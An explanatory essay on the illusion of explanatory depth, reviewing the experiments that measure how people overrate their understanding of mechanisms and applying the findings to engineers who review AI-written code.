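# The Illusion of Explanatory Depth in Engineers' Judgements of Their Own Understanding

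## What the illusion is and how self-judgement is scored

The illusion of explanatory depth is the tendency of people to overrate how well they can explain how something works, an error that becomes apparent when they try. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named it in 2002, after experiments in which people lowered their ratings of their own understanding once they had written out an explanation. Waytz (2017), in *The Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, uses a refrigerator as an example. He supposes that most of a hundred people in the street would say they understand how one works, but that asking them for a detailed, step-by-step account would produce "silence or stammering". The effect also occurs with natural phenomena such as earthquakes and tides.

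Engineers routinely judge whether they understand a module well enough to change it, or a colleague's change well enough to approve it. For most of the history of software, someone on the team had written the code, but that is now less often true. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), the company's AI model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. This self-reported figure counts the lines merged to production that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. The company considers it conservative because its attribution has gaps and the remaining lines include auto-generated code that no person typed.

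The engineers' part has shifted towards directing and reviewing, and there is more to review. Anthropic reports that a typical engineer merged eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though it says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. It also describes human code review as a new bottleneck. One employee, writing about days when everything breaks, said, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." The remark illustrates the worry but doesn't measure it. An engineer who reads a finished function may find it clear without ever having to state how it works, whereas writing it requires deciding what each line does. The direct evidence on whether engineers in that position misjudge their understanding is recent, small in scale and partly favourable to self-ratings.

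### Using a lock and explaining one

A woman who has locked the same front door every day for ten years might rate her understanding of how the lock works as 6 on a scale from 1 to 7. If she is then asked to write down the steps, she might write that the key goes in, its teeth match something inside, and the cylinder turns. She may have heard that there are pins, but be unable to explain what they do or why a key with one notch cut slightly wrong will not open the door.

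In a cylinder lock, the key enters a round plug, which has to rotate inside a fixed barrel before the bolt can move. Time's *Picking Jones's Locker* describes the design that Linus Yale invented in 1848, in which a row of small holes, usually five, runs along the key slot, each holding a loose pin. Each hole continues up into the barrel, where a spring presses a second pin down onto the first. Without a key, the upper pins lie across the joint between plug and barrel and stop the plug from turning. The right key lifts each pair of pins until the point where they meet is exactly at the surface of the plug. No pin then crosses the joint, so the plug can turn. A single wrong notch keeps the lock shut, because a notch that is too shallow pushes the lower pin up into the barrel, and one that is too deep leaves the upper pin partly in the plug.

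The woman can't produce anything like this, so she lowers her rating to 3. Her first estimate was the illusion, since she knows as much about the lock now as she did ten minutes earlier.

She was right to think that she understood something. She had functional understanding, which means knowing what a system is for and how to use it, but the written explanation required mechanistic understanding, which means knowing how the system's parts interact to produce what it does. In software, an engineer can easily have the first without the second. She may know that a cache makes lookups faster and how to call it, but not which entries it discards when memory runs out or what happens when two processes write to it at once. Functional understanding is enough for much work. Zemla and Corral (2024), in *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, point out that a person can ride a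 bicycle, and even trace a fault to a loose chain, without completely understanding how it works. Mechanistic understanding is more useful for answering new questions. Someone who knows what the pins in a lock do can work out that a locksmith makes an old lock accept a different key by putting in pins of other lengths, which a person couldn't learn just from opening the door, even over a lifetime.

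"How does this work?" can mean either how to use a device or how its mechanism operates. Zemla and Corral observe that someone who asks this while trying to pair a phone with a wireless speaker wants to know which button to press, not how short-range radio works. So people asked how well they understand how a thing works may honestly report how well they can use it.

Zemla and Corral asked 329 undergraduates to rate how well they understood the workings of 41 devices, including a car, a stapler and a desk fan, on a seven-point scale from "not at all" to "extremely well". Students were randomly assigned to see photographs of the devices either whole or with their parts exposed, such as the car with its bonnet up and the stapler in six pieces. The average rating was 5.37 for the whole devices and 4.22 for the exposed ones. Forty of the 41 devices were rated higher when shown whole, while the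 ratings for the spray bottle were practically the same. Nobody had to explain how a device worked, so we can't tell which group judged itself more accurately. But the results show that self-ratings can shift by more than a point when the devices, and presumably the raters' knowledge, stay the same.

### Two effects that resemble it

The illusion of explanatory depth is more selective than general overconfidence, which would lead people to overrate themselves on any subject. Mills and Keil (2004), in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, note that adults assess their knowledge of facts, procedures and narratives much more accurately than their ability to explain. In the 2002 experiments, according to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, people overestimated their grasp of causal mechanisms more than their knowledge of national capitals, film plots or how to cook pasta.

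The Dunning-Kruger effect, which David Dunning and Justin Kruger described in 1999, is a pattern across people of differing skill, in which those with low ability in an area overrate it. The illusion of explanatory depth is a gap within one person between what she thought she could explain and what she can actually explain, and it does not depend on being bad at the subject. *Understanding, fast and shallow* lists reports of it in experts and children as well as in novice adults, and *The Curse of Expertise* (2016) reports it among people with more education on topics from their own field of study.

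*Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that the illusion of explanatory depth plays a part in the Dunning-Kruger effect. Some of that effect is due to regression to the mean. People who score lowest on a test have probably had some bad luck, so even a fair estimate of their own ability will look too high beside that score. Researchers disagree about how much of the effect this explains. The same problem applies to any study that groups engineers by their marks on one short test and then compares the groups' self-ratings.

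### Bias and resolution

Judging the accuracy of self-ratings requires comparing them with something else, usually marks on a test of the same material. The ratings and marks must be on the same scale, so both are usually rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A rating r on a scale from 1 to 7 becomes (r − 1)/6, which turns a 1 into 0, a 4 into 0.5 and a 7 into 1. A test score becomes the fraction of the available marks earned.

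Two quantities then describe the match. Bias is the average gap between ratings and scores:

bias = mean of (rating − score)

Bias is positive when people overrate themselves and negative when they underrate themselves. Resolution is how well the ratings put people or items in the same order as the test scores do. A common measure is the correlation between ratings and scores, which is 1 when the two rise together along a straight line, near 0 when they have no linear relation, and negative when higher ratings tend to go with lower scores.

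An invented example of five engineers shows how much the two can differ. Each engineer rated their understanding of the same service and then took a test on it.

| Engineer | Rating | Score | Rating − score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| D | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| E | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Mean | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.26 |

The bias is 0.26, about a quarter of the scale, and all five engineers overrate themselves. To calculate the correlation, we multiply each engineer's difference from the mean rating by their difference from the mean score and add up the products, which gives 0.070. The squared differences add up to 0.052 for the ratings and 0.100 for the scores. Dividing 0.070 by the square root of 0.052 × 0.100 gives a correlation of about 0.97. The ratings put the engineers in the same order as the scores, except that B and C gave themselves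 the same rating although C did better on the test.

How much harm the bias does depends on how the ratings are used. A team lead looking for the person who knows the service best will correctly pick A from the ratings. But if the lead wants only reviewers who would score at least 0.6 and takes the ratings at face value, all five will be accepted, though only A and C meet the standard. Using ratings as approvals is closer to the second case, because an approval implies that someone understood enough, whether or not they understood more than a colleague.

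The opposite failure is also possible. Suppose the five scores stay the same but engineers A to E rate themselves 0.3, 0.6, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7. The mean rating now equals the mean score, 0.50, so the bias is zero, but the correlation is −0.9. The engineer who knows most gives the lowest rating and the one who knows least gives the highest, and their errors cancel in the average. Self-ratings can therefore be "accurate on average" even when engineers who know more tend to rate themselves lower, which is why a study needs to report both bias and correlation.

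Resolution can also describe one person across several items. If an engineer rates her understanding of ten modules and takes a test on each, the correlation between her ratings and her scores shows whether she knows which modules she understands least. This is a different skill from knowing where she stands among her colleagues, and evidence for one does not establish the other.

### What a 6 out of 7 is worth in marks

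The bias of 0.26 depends on a decision about how to convert ratings into test marks, because a rating of 6 out of 7 has no natural equivalent in marks. The formula turns it into 0.83, but people who choose "extremely well" at the top of the scale or "somewhat" at the midpoint aren't necessarily predicting full or half marks on a particular test. The woman with the lock might reasonably have meant that she understands it better than most household objects. If a researcher decided that a 6 means "can name the main parts and say how most of them interact", and that such a person ought to get 60% on the test, a score of 0.5 would make her rating 0.1 too high. Under the standard formula, it would be 0.33 too high.

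The difficulty of the test affects the measured bias just as much. If easier questions replaced some of the hard ones in the invented panel, so that every engineer's score rose by 0.26, the bias would vanish although nobody had learned anything or changed a rating. The bias also depends on how much depth the marking scheme requires for full marks, which is its writer's choice. A full account of the lock might stop at the pins and springs, or it might go on to how a spring stores force. The wording and setting of the rating question matter too. Zemla and Corral's two groups differ by 0.19 on the 0-to-1 scale, so a photograph alone could account for a gap about three-quarters the size of the panel's bias.

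Resolution depends less on how ratings are converted to scores. Adding a constant to every score or stretching the rating scale evenly does not change the correlation, and even an uneven conversion preserves the order of the ratings as long as a higher rating always converts to a higher number. However, a precise estimate of resolution requires many people. For five engineers drawn from a larger group, the usual 95% interval around a correlation of 0.97 runs from about 0.6 to almost 1.

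Comparing bias between groups is safer than relying on a single figure. If two groups answer the same question and take the same test, a poor conversion between self-ratings and test scores distorts both results in much the same way, so a difference between the groups is still meaningful. A claim that engineers overrate themselves by 26% means little without the rating scale, the test and the conversion rule.

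The standard experiment on the illusion, known as the rate, explain, re-rate procedure, doesn't need the conversion. People rate their understanding, write a step-by-step explanation and then rate their understanding again on the same scale. The drop in the woman's rating from 6 to 3 is the difference between two of her own ratings, with no test mark involved. It shows how far she revised her opinion of her understanding, but not how much of the lock she can explain.

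## The rate, explain, re-rate experiment and what it shows

Rozenblit and Keil's procedure gives people several chances to revise a rating, each after examining what they know more closely. It begins with training on the scale. Wilson, in *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, describes instructions that use pictures to show what someone with a low, middling or high understanding of a crossbow (1, 4 or 7 on the scale) could explain about it. Without this training, people would have to decide for themselves what a 7 requires.

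According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, participants then rated how well they understood how 48 items work, including a zipper and a can opener, and wrote explanations of four of them. Each explanation had to be a chain of steps, each causing the next. An explanation of a cylinder lock, one of Rozenblit and Keil's devices, would have a gap if it stopped at "the key lifts the pins."

After writing their explanations, participants rated themselves again. Ylikoski (2009), in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, notes that the new rating is of what people knew at the start.

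Participants then faced a diagnostic question, which they could answer only if they knew the mechanism, and rated their understanding again. In *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011) repeated the procedure with a manual air pump and asked how pulling the handle makes air enter the chamber. A fluent writer can leave the part she doesn't know out of an explanation, but a question like this tests that part directly. Finally, participants read a short expert explanation and used it to re-rate their original knowledge. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz also had their participants rate how well they understood the device after reading the explanation. That last rating is a useful check, since people who had merely become more pessimistic about their abilities would have no reason to raise it.

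Ylikoski reports that ratings dropped strongly over the successive re-ratings, and that participants were often shocked by their own ignorance. *Understanding, fast and shallow* gives an effect size (Cohen's d) of 0.49 for two of Rozenblit and Keil's studies, which means that ratings fell by about half a standard deviation on average. The drop varies a good deal between devices. Wilson cites an earlier study from her laboratory in which 51 people explained five devices, and ratings fell significantly for four of them, with effect sizes from 0.37 for a can opener to 0.83 for a car's ignition system.

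Many later studies leave out the diagnostic question and the expert's account. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023) call this shorter version standard in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*. It is quicker to run, but only the participant's own sense of how the explanation went can then change their rating.

### Facts, recipes and film plots

The illusion is weaker for facts and narratives than for devices, and Rozenblit and Keil found none for procedures such as baking a cake, according to Silk-Eglit and Kurtz. This counts against the explanation that people simply rate themselves generously at first and then back down, because their ratings should then fall whatever the subject.

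This contrast partly serves as a control. People who re-rate their knowledge of a recipe also get time to reflect and a second chance to answer, so those two things alone can't be enough to lower every rating. But the control is indirect because recipes and zippers differ in many ways besides whether they have a mechanism. A cleaner test would have everyone rate their understanding of the same zipper twice and have only some of them explain it in between.

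Part of the contrast has since weakened. Meyers's later thesis, *A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion of Understanding*, contains six preregistered experiments, each with a plan recorded before the data were collected. Contrary to the earlier finding, people showed the illusion for the plots of familiar films, but they still did not show it for common procedures. On this evidence, the illusion seems to affect most kinds of knowledge other than knowing how to do something. An engineer who rates her ability to restart a failed service highly might be right about that but wrong about why restarting it helps.

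Mills and Keil studied the question in children, with 48 each in kindergarten, second grade and fourth grade, and had adults rate the children's explanations. A child who lowers her rating after explaining something may have found a real gap in her understanding, or she may have explained it well and lost confidence. Her own two ratings look the same in both cases, so the original procedure cannot distinguish them, but the adults' ratings can help.

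Silk-Eglit and Kurtz suspected a different kind of mismatch, in which the first rating reflects functional understanding and the later ones mechanistic understanding. They had 83 undergraduates rate 15 objects and then explain two, a zipper and the air pump. Some students received the original instructions, while others were told to rate their knowledge of the physical workings specifically. The drop from the first rating to the one after the diagnostic question was 0.6 of a standard deviation smaller under the specific instructions, and for the pump it disappeared.

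On this view, much of the illusion arises because students judge different things from one rating to the next. The result also looks firmer than it is, because the combined analysis counts each student's two devices as separate observations, although a cautious student is likely to be cautious about both. Half of the students had also done an exercise meant to deepen their explanations, in which they compared the device with similar objects. It made their ratings fall further, but because nobody marked the explanations, we can't tell whether they were no better or the students now had a clearer idea of what a good one required.

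### Drawing a bicycle

A test of knowledge avoids this difficulty. In three experiments published in 2006, a psychologist at the University of Liverpool asked people to complete a sketch of a bicycle by drawing the missing parts of the frame, the pedals and the chain. They then tried to pick the correct version of each from four pictures, to identify anyone who knew the answer but couldn't draw it. Before and after, they rated from 1 to 7 how much they knew about how bicycles work.

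Only faults that would seriously impair the bicycle counted as errors, so poor drawing did not affect the score. Some people drew a rigid bar joining the front and back wheels, which would make steering impossible. Others put the pedals where they could not drive the chain. The most common mistake was to run the chain around both wheels, so that it would have to stretch whenever the rider turned. In the first experiment, 36% of participants made an error with the chain.

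| Group | People | At least one drawing error | At least one picture error | Rating before | Rating after | Correlation of first rating with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-experts, no hint | 81 | 44% | 40% | 4.6 | 4.5 | −0.43 |
| Non-experts, told the purpose | 94 | 60% | 55% | 4.2 | 4.0 | −0.36 |
| Cycling experts | 68 | 9% | 13% | 5.4 | 5.6 | −0.35 |

Even the participants who rarely or never cycled had some familiarity with bicycles, since 97% had learned to ride and 45% owned one. The second group was told to think about what the pedals and chain do, but this did not reduce their errors. Their error rate was higher largely because the group included a larger share of women, who made more errors than men in all three experiments. When another 58 non-experts could look at a real bicycle while they worked, only 16% made a drawing error, so the task was not too hard.

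The correlations are negative because people with higher ratings made fewer errors. The ratings had some resolution, but not much, since a correlation of −0.43 means that they account for less than a fifth of the variation in errors. The correlation among the cycling experts is harder to interpret because most of them made no errors, which left little variation to account for.

It is less certain that the non-experts overrated themselves than their drawings suggest. A rating of 4.6 becomes 0.60 on the 0-to-1 scale, which is close to the 56% of the first group who drew a bicycle without a serious fault. As with the lock, deciding whether a person who misplaces the chain deserves a 2 or a 4 requires a conversion rule. Even without such a rule, the test shows that many people who use and see a common machine can't say how its main parts connect.

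Many non-experts had drawn bicycles that couldn't be ridden, yet their average second ratings were only 0.1 or 0.2 of a point lower than their first, too little to be statistically significant, though several remarked afterwards on how little they turned out to know. The experts, who had mostly done well, raised their ratings by 0.2 of a point. This change was significant, so people seem to have had some sense of how the test had gone.

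If working through the bicycle had helped people judge their own knowledge more accurately, their second ratings should have matched their errors better than their first ones did. The correlation strengthened slightly in the first group, from −0.43 to −0.48, and weakened in the other two, from −0.36 to −0.32 and from −0.35 to −0.29. The task involved drawing rather than explaining, and nobody had told the participants which answers were wrong. Still, these results compare both sets of ratings directly with tested knowledge, and the second ratings matched it no better overall.

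### When nobody explains anything

The usual inference from a falling rating is that people rated themselves too highly, noticed a gap in their understanding when they explained, and moved their rating closer to the truth. But a rating might also fall for reasons unrelated to explaining.

One candidate explanation is regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme measurements to be followed by less extreme ones. Suppose a hundred engineers all feel they understand a service at about level 4, but their answers vary randomly by a point either way. On Monday, half write 5 and half write 3. On Tuesday they answer again, and their answers vary independently of Monday's. Those who wrote 5 now average 4, an apparent loss of one point, and those who wrote 3 gain one on average. The average for all hundred is 4 on both days.

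Wilson discusses regression to the mean as a rival explanation of the illusion. A team lead who asks only the engineers with the highest ratings to explain the service should expect their ratings to fall even if the explanations teach them nothing. A study that keeps everyone and chooses the items in advance is much less exposed to this problem, because ratings that drift down are balanced by others that drift up. The first ratings in Meyers and colleagues' experiments averaged between about 3.5 and 4.1, close to the middle of the scale, with plenty of room to move either way, so regression alone would not be expected to lower the average.

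Meyers and colleagues raise the more serious possibility that second ratings might be lower for nearly everyone. They point to research on initial elevation, the finding that people often give higher answers to questions about themselves the first time than they do later. People may also take being asked the same question twice as a hint that their first answer was exaggerated. Or they may interpret "understand" differently once they have seen that the experimenter wants a causal chain.

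In the second experiment, participants rated their understanding of six mechanical devices. The researchers then randomly assigned them either to explain one device or, as a control, to retype a paragraph describing a bedroom. The paragraph was about as long as a typical explanation and was shown as an image so that nobody could copy and paste it. Everyone then rated their understanding of all six devices again. Both times, participants were reminded that understanding meant being able to produce an explanation from first step to last, which made them less likely to interpret the scale differently the second time.

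The third experiment used the same design with two devices, two natural phenomena and two economic questions, such as how trade with China affects the average American. The first experiment had 240 participants and no retyping group. The second had 327 participants and the third had 264. Participants in all three were recruited online.

| Experiment and item | First rating | Second rating | Fall |
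|---|---|---|---|
| 1: item explained | 3.99 | 3.60 | 0.39 |
| 1: items not explained | 3.99 | 3.45 | 0.54 |
| 2: item explained | 3.47 | 3.11 | 0.36 |
| 2: items not explained | 3.47 | 3.03 | 0.44 |
| 2: retyping group | 3.56 | 3.37 | 0.19 |
| 3: item explained | 4.07 | 3.86 | 0.21 |
| 3: items not explained | 4.01 | 3.59 | 0.42 |
| 3: retyping group | 4.10 | 3.95 | 0.15 |

People who only retyped a paragraph lowered their ratings by 0.19 in one experiment and 0.15 in the other. In the second experiment, that is about half of the 0.36 fall for the item that people explained. Without this comparison group, the whole fall would have appeared to come from the explanation.

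The remaining difference is small and uncertain. In the second experiment, ratings of the explained item fell by 0.17 of a point more, on the seven-point scale, than ratings did in the retyping group. Meyers and colleagues report a p-value of 0.046 from a one-tailed test, which checks only for a larger fall. The more common two-tailed test would give about 0.09. In the third experiment the difference is 0.06, and the paper reports no separate test of it. Weighting the two differences by their precision, estimated from the published statistics, gives an average of roughly 0.13, with a 95% interval from about zero to 0.3.

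That doesn't make the original effect an artefact. Each person in these experiments explained only one item, and none of them received the crossbow training or faced a diagnostic question. Meyers and colleagues also note that earlier studies usually found no fall in their control groups, although the designs differed from theirs. In the third experiment, 119 people completed the explanation version and 145 the retyping version, which suggests that some participants gave up when they had to explain. The published fall is too small if the people who left would have lowered their ratings the most, and too large if they would have kept their ratings the same.

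### Doubting what one hasn't explained

The most surprising result in the table is that participants also lowered their ratings for items they had not explained. After trying to explain how a zipper works, they rated their understanding of helicopters and sewing machines lower. In the third experiment the effect extended across subject areas, and people who had written about a speedometer also became less sure how snow forms. These drops were clearly larger than those in the retyping group.

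This fits poorly with the usual account, in which ratings drop because an explanation uncovers particular gaps. If that were so, writing about a zipper should not change how well people think they understand snow. In the first experiment, Meyers and colleagues also had participants rate how similar the devices were, and found no sign that explaining one device affected understanding ratings more for similar devices than for dissimilar ones.

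In all three experiments, average ratings fell slightly further for the unexplained items than for the explained one. The published effect sizes exaggerate this gap, because the average of five unexplained items varies less from person to person than the rating of a single explained item, and dividing by a smaller standard deviation produces a larger d. Meyers and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from the difference, because the pattern was reversed for some items.

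Wilson found the same thing with a procedure closer to the original. Her students received the crossbow training, rated twelve devices and explained six of them, re-rating each one immediately after writing about it. They then re-rated the six they had not explained. Among the 69 students she analysed, ratings over all twelve devices fell from 4.12 to 3.40, and final ratings were significantly lower for the unexplained devices than for the explained ones. This difference may be due to the order of the re-ratings, because students re-rated the first explained device after one attempt at explaining but the unexplained devices after six, when they had more reason to be discouraged.

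In Meyers and colleagues' third experiment, people who explained how a speedometer works raised their ratings for speedometers on average but lowered them for everything else. The same happened with snow. Meyers and colleagues consider whether participants had guessed that the experimenter wanted lower ratings and obliged, but find that this doesn't explain the pattern well. A participant who was simply trying to please would be expected to treat all six items alike.

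Two models could account for the spread. In Meyers and colleagues' linked illusions model, people hold separate illusions about separate things, and failing to explain one of them produces a general feeling of ignorance that weakens the others. In their general overconfidence model, people have a single inflated opinion of all their knowledge, and any failed explanation can lower it. The models differ on whether some kinds of knowledge are immune. If procedures are immune, general overconfidence is the wrong description, and the thesis did find them immune when people explained procedures themselves.

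Another result in the thesis fits neither model well. With the design of the two controlled experiments, the illusion disappeared when common procedures were mixed in with the other items. Explaining something easy may restore people's confidence, or easy items on the list may change what a high rating means. Whatever the reason, a person's rating of one item evidently depends on what else they have been asked about.

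### Two effects of one explanation

The thesis proposes that explaining an item makes people notice gaps in their knowledge of it, and also temporarily makes them feel less knowledgeable about most other things.

The evidence for the first effect comes from the quality of the explanations. Meyers had ChatGPT score each explanation, then compared the score with how well the person had claimed to understand the item. People whose explanations fell furthest short of their claims lowered their ratings of the explained item the most. Ratings of other items also fell, but by amounts unrelated to the quality of the explanation.

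Some of that correlation would arise even if people learned nothing from explaining, because both quantities depend on the same first rating. If someone's first rating is a 6 that is too high by chance, her explanation is more likely to fall short of it, and her rating also has more room to drop. Wilson's data help here because she measured the explanations without reference to the first rating. Research assistants counted the causal links in each explanation, meaning statements that one part acts on another. Students who wrote fewer links lowered their ratings more for the devices they explained, but the number of links did not predict how their ratings changed for the devices they left unexplained.

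This also explains why ratings of explained items can fall, on average, by about as much as ratings of unexplained ones, even if explaining exposes particular gaps. People who explain something well have grounds to keep or raise their rating, and their increases offset the decreases of people who explain it badly. The cycling experts, for example, raised their ratings after drawing their bicycles correctly. The average can therefore hide individual changes that do reflect what people know.

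It is less clear how long either effect lasts. Wilson brought 133 students back after 7 to 10 days. Their ratings for the devices they had explained had recovered a little but were still below where they had begun. She takes this as evidence against regression to the mean, arguing that a statistical accident would have reversed itself. However, every student had explained something, and the ratings would also have stayed down if first answers are simply higher than all later ones. Telling the difference would require a group that rated the devices twice without explaining any. In the second session, students also gave low ratings, averaging about 2.9, to six new devices. That might be caution carried over from the week before, but the new devices included an air conditioner and a humidifier, which may just be harder to understand than a can opener.

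### What a lower rating is evidence of

Several laboratories have found that people lower their ratings of how well they understand a mechanism after trying to explain it, and that their ratings for procedures do not fall in this way. But the size of the fall is not a sound measure of the size of the illusion. Some of the fall occurs when people simply rate themselves twice, and some reflects a loss of confidence that extends to things they never tried to explain. Where the first question was vague, some may also occur because people switch from rating their functional understanding to rating their mechanistic understanding.

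The lower rating is not necessarily more accurate. A person who explains a zipper badly and then lowers her rating for snow has learned nothing about snow, and her first rating may have been right. If an engineer struggles to explain one module and then says that she doesn't really understand the other nine either, her lead has a good reason to look again at the first module but much weaker evidence about the rest.

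The strongest evidence that people overrate their knowledge of particular things comes from checking their explanations, such as by counting causal links or seeing whether a bicycle's chain runs to the back wheel, because the result doesn't depend on how the person feels afterwards. A participant might explain a bicycle as having a chain around both wheels, which would not work, and still leave her rating at 5. By the standard measure she has shown no illusion, because her rating didn't fall.

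## Why people feel they understand more than they do

People rate their understanding of a zipper in a few seconds, which is too little time to work through the mechanism and find the gaps in their knowledge. Zemla and Corral point out that people rely instead on quick cues, such as how familiar the object is. These cues are often accurate, since people tend to know more about things they have handled often, but a strong cue is misleading when knowledge of the mechanism is weak.

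Psychologists have proposed several cues that may lead people to overrate their understanding, and a single rating can draw on more than one of them. Most of the experiments used household devices, quiz questions or historical events. To show what the findings might mean for software, this section uses the example of a hypothetical engineer reviewing a function that a coding agent wrote to retry failed card payments. Everything below about this engineer is inferred from experiments on other topics.

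### Taking function for mechanism

The simplest explanation is that when asked how a device works, people rate how well they understand what it does. Zemla and Corral's results fit this explanation, because people gave lower ratings when the photographs showed exposed parts. But a student who sees a stapler in six pieces and can't identify two of them learns that she knows less than she thought, so she would have good reason to lower her rating even if she had never confused the two kinds of understanding.

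Zemla and Corral's second experiment therefore had no pictures. Another 381 undergraduates, randomly assigned to three groups, rated the same 41 devices. With each device, one group also judged whether a statement about a mechanism was true or false, for instance that scars heal because the body releases serotonin into the wound. The second group judged statements about purposes, such as why people use alarm clocks, and the third only rated the devices. None of the statements concerned the 41 devices, and nobody learned which answers were right, so the statements couldn't teach participants anything about the devices they were rating.

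Ratings averaged 4.84 in the group with mechanistic statements, 5.10 in the group with functional statements and 5.11 in the group with none. The mechanistic group rated 36 of the 41 devices lower than the functional group did. The functional group and the group with no statements had almost identical averages, which may mean that people think about function by default, though Zemla and Corral warn against concluding much from the lack of a difference.

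The gap of about 0.26 is less than a quarter of the gap between the two sets of photographs. Perhaps statements about scars are a weak way to get people thinking about mechanisms, or perhaps much of the earlier gap came from students seeing parts they didn't recognise. The mechanistic statements were also harder than the functional ones, and a run of hard questions might make people doubt themselves in general. Zemla and Corral suggest testing this by giving people difficult mathematics problems instead. If that lowered their ratings of staplers just as much, the experiment would no longer support the confusion account. The researchers do have some evidence against general discouragement, which should lower all ratings about equally. The devices whose ratings differed most between the photographs also tended to differ most between the two kinds of statement, although the correlation was a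 modest 0.32 and came from two separate samples of students.

Confusing function with mechanism cannot easily explain the illusion for earthquakes and tides, because they have no purpose to mistake for a mechanism. Rozenblit and Keil found a somewhat larger illusion for devices than for natural phenomena, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance, and they concluded that this confusion was a small factor. Participants had also been trained to use the rating scale, so any who still rated their understanding of function were ignoring a fairly clear instruction.

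The account also predicts that people who know a mechanism but not its purpose will rate their understanding higher when they think about the mechanism. Zemla and Corral's example is the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek geared device whose precise function has long puzzled archaeologists. Such cases are rare among kitchen objects but less rare in old software, where an engineer can sometimes follow every line of a function without knowing its purpose.

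With new AI-written code, she is more likely to be in the opposite position. If the agent has named the function "retry_failed_payment" and put a one-line summary above it, she knows its purpose before reading any of the code, so the functional cue is probably strong. But before approving the change, she may need to know whether a retry can charge a customer twice, which she can't learn from the name.

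### Seeing the parts

In 2002, Rozenblit and Keil found a strong positive correlation between people's first ratings of how well they understood a device and the device's ratio of visible to hidden parts. They proposed that people who can see how a device works can put together an explanation on the spot, and then mistake that ability for knowledge they hold in memory. Meyers and colleagues describe a related error, in which people focus on the parts they can see and neglect the ones they can't.

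This may not contradict the results with the photographs, because Rozenblit and Keil's correlation compares different devices, and devices whose parts are mostly visible tend to have fewer parts. A bicycle has relatively few parts, nearly all visible, while a television has many behind a panel. People might rate their understanding of the bicycle higher simply because there is less to understand. Zemla and Corral avoided this problem by having both groups rate the same devices.

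Their experiment is better evidence about how seeing parts affects ratings, but it doesn't quite test Rozenblit and Keil's idea. A dismantled stapler shows what the parts look like but not how they push on each other, whereas anyone can turn a bicycle's pedals and watch the chain move. A closer test would show people the same working device in either a clear or an opaque case, ask them to rate their understanding, and then test them with the device out of sight. Visible parts would be a misleading cue if the clear case raised ratings more than test scores, but if it raised both equally, people would have learned something by looking.

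An engineer reading a payment function can see every line and trace a path through it. But the code doesn't show what happens when two servers run the function at the same moment, or what the payment company's software does if the connection drops halfway. Seeing the code could raise her rating of her own understanding because so much is visible, or lower it because she notices an unfamiliar call.

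### Familiarity and ease

Zemla and Corral describe an older experiment in which Nickerson and Adams showed people fifteen drawings of an American penny, only one of which was correct. Fewer than half picked the right one. Handling a coin every day makes it easy to recognise and bring to mind, an ease of processing that psychologists call "fluency". People seem to treat fluency as a sign of understanding, though it can come from repetition alone.

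A good test of fluency's effect would make something easier to process without adding information about it. Some experiments come close. In one, people rated their understanding of neuroscience findings higher when the findings came with an image of brain activation than when they came with a bar graph of the same information. In another, people became more confident that they could land a plane safely after watching a video of a pilot landing one, although a professional pilot called the video "100% useless". Both results show that ratings can rise without a gain in knowledge, but neither isolates the effect of fluency. The brain image might have impressed people rather than made the text easier to process, and the video might have made landing a plane seem like something an ordinary person could attempt. Flanagin and Lew (2023) studied fluency more directly, using information from the web,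 and report only "qualified support" for the idea that easier processing leads people to judge their own abilities more highly.

Another approach is to interfere with how people check their understanding. People may form a quick impression of how well they understand something, then correct it by trying to recall what they know. If so, preventing the correction should make the illusion larger. Christian Gaviria and Javier Corredor tested this in *Understanding, fast and shallow* with 255 Colombian students, who rated their understanding of eight events in their country's recent history. While giving each rating, about half the students had to remember a simple pattern of three coloured boxes and could take as long as they liked. The rest had to remember an irregular pattern of four boxes and two nonsense syllables, and had four seconds to answer. Every student then explained one of the events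 and rated their understanding of it again.

Ratings fell by an average of 0.99 points. They fell about 0.35 points more among the students with the heavier load, as predicted, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.06). A clearer result was that, in both groups, students who did worse on the memory tasks lowered their ratings more after explaining, with correlations of −0.23 and −0.26.

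Gaviria and Corredor then fitted a statistical model in which the load hurts memory performance and poor memory performance enlarges the illusion. They describe this analysis as exploratory, and the model fits the data poorly by the usual standards. They could randomly assign the load but not how well a student coped with it, so students with weaker working memory might overrate themselves even with nothing to remember. They also consider whether students who found the memory tasks easy mistook that ease for an understanding of history. That would have raised those students' first ratings and made their later falls larger, the reverse of the pattern in the data.

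The same students answered three short arithmetic problems, each designed to have a tempting wrong answer. In an example of this type from Zemla and Corral, soup and crackers cost $4.50 together, and the soup costs $4 more than the crackers. Many people think the crackers cost 50 cents, but they cost 25. Students who resisted the tempting answers lowered their ratings less, as one would expect if the illusion comes partly from accepting first impressions. Zemla and Corral used similar problems and found that people who did well on them rated their understanding of devices lower in the first experiment, but not in the second. The evidence that quick impressions contribute to the illusion is suggestive but somewhat inconsistent.

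Fluency is probably one of the strongest cues that make the engineer feel she understands the code. Language models tend to produce code with conventional names, regular formatting and tidy comments, and she has seen hundreds of retry loops before. A colleague's awkward code might slow her down and make her ask what it does, but the agent's version might not, even if it contains the same mistake.

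### Mistaking access for knowledge

People also overrate what they know when the answer is close at hand. In 2015, Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil published nine experiments on internet searches. Fisher summarises the result as an illusion in which people who search online count the information there as their own knowledge. Flanagin and Lew recount that participants also believed they would be better at answering questions in areas their searches hadn't covered, such as American history.

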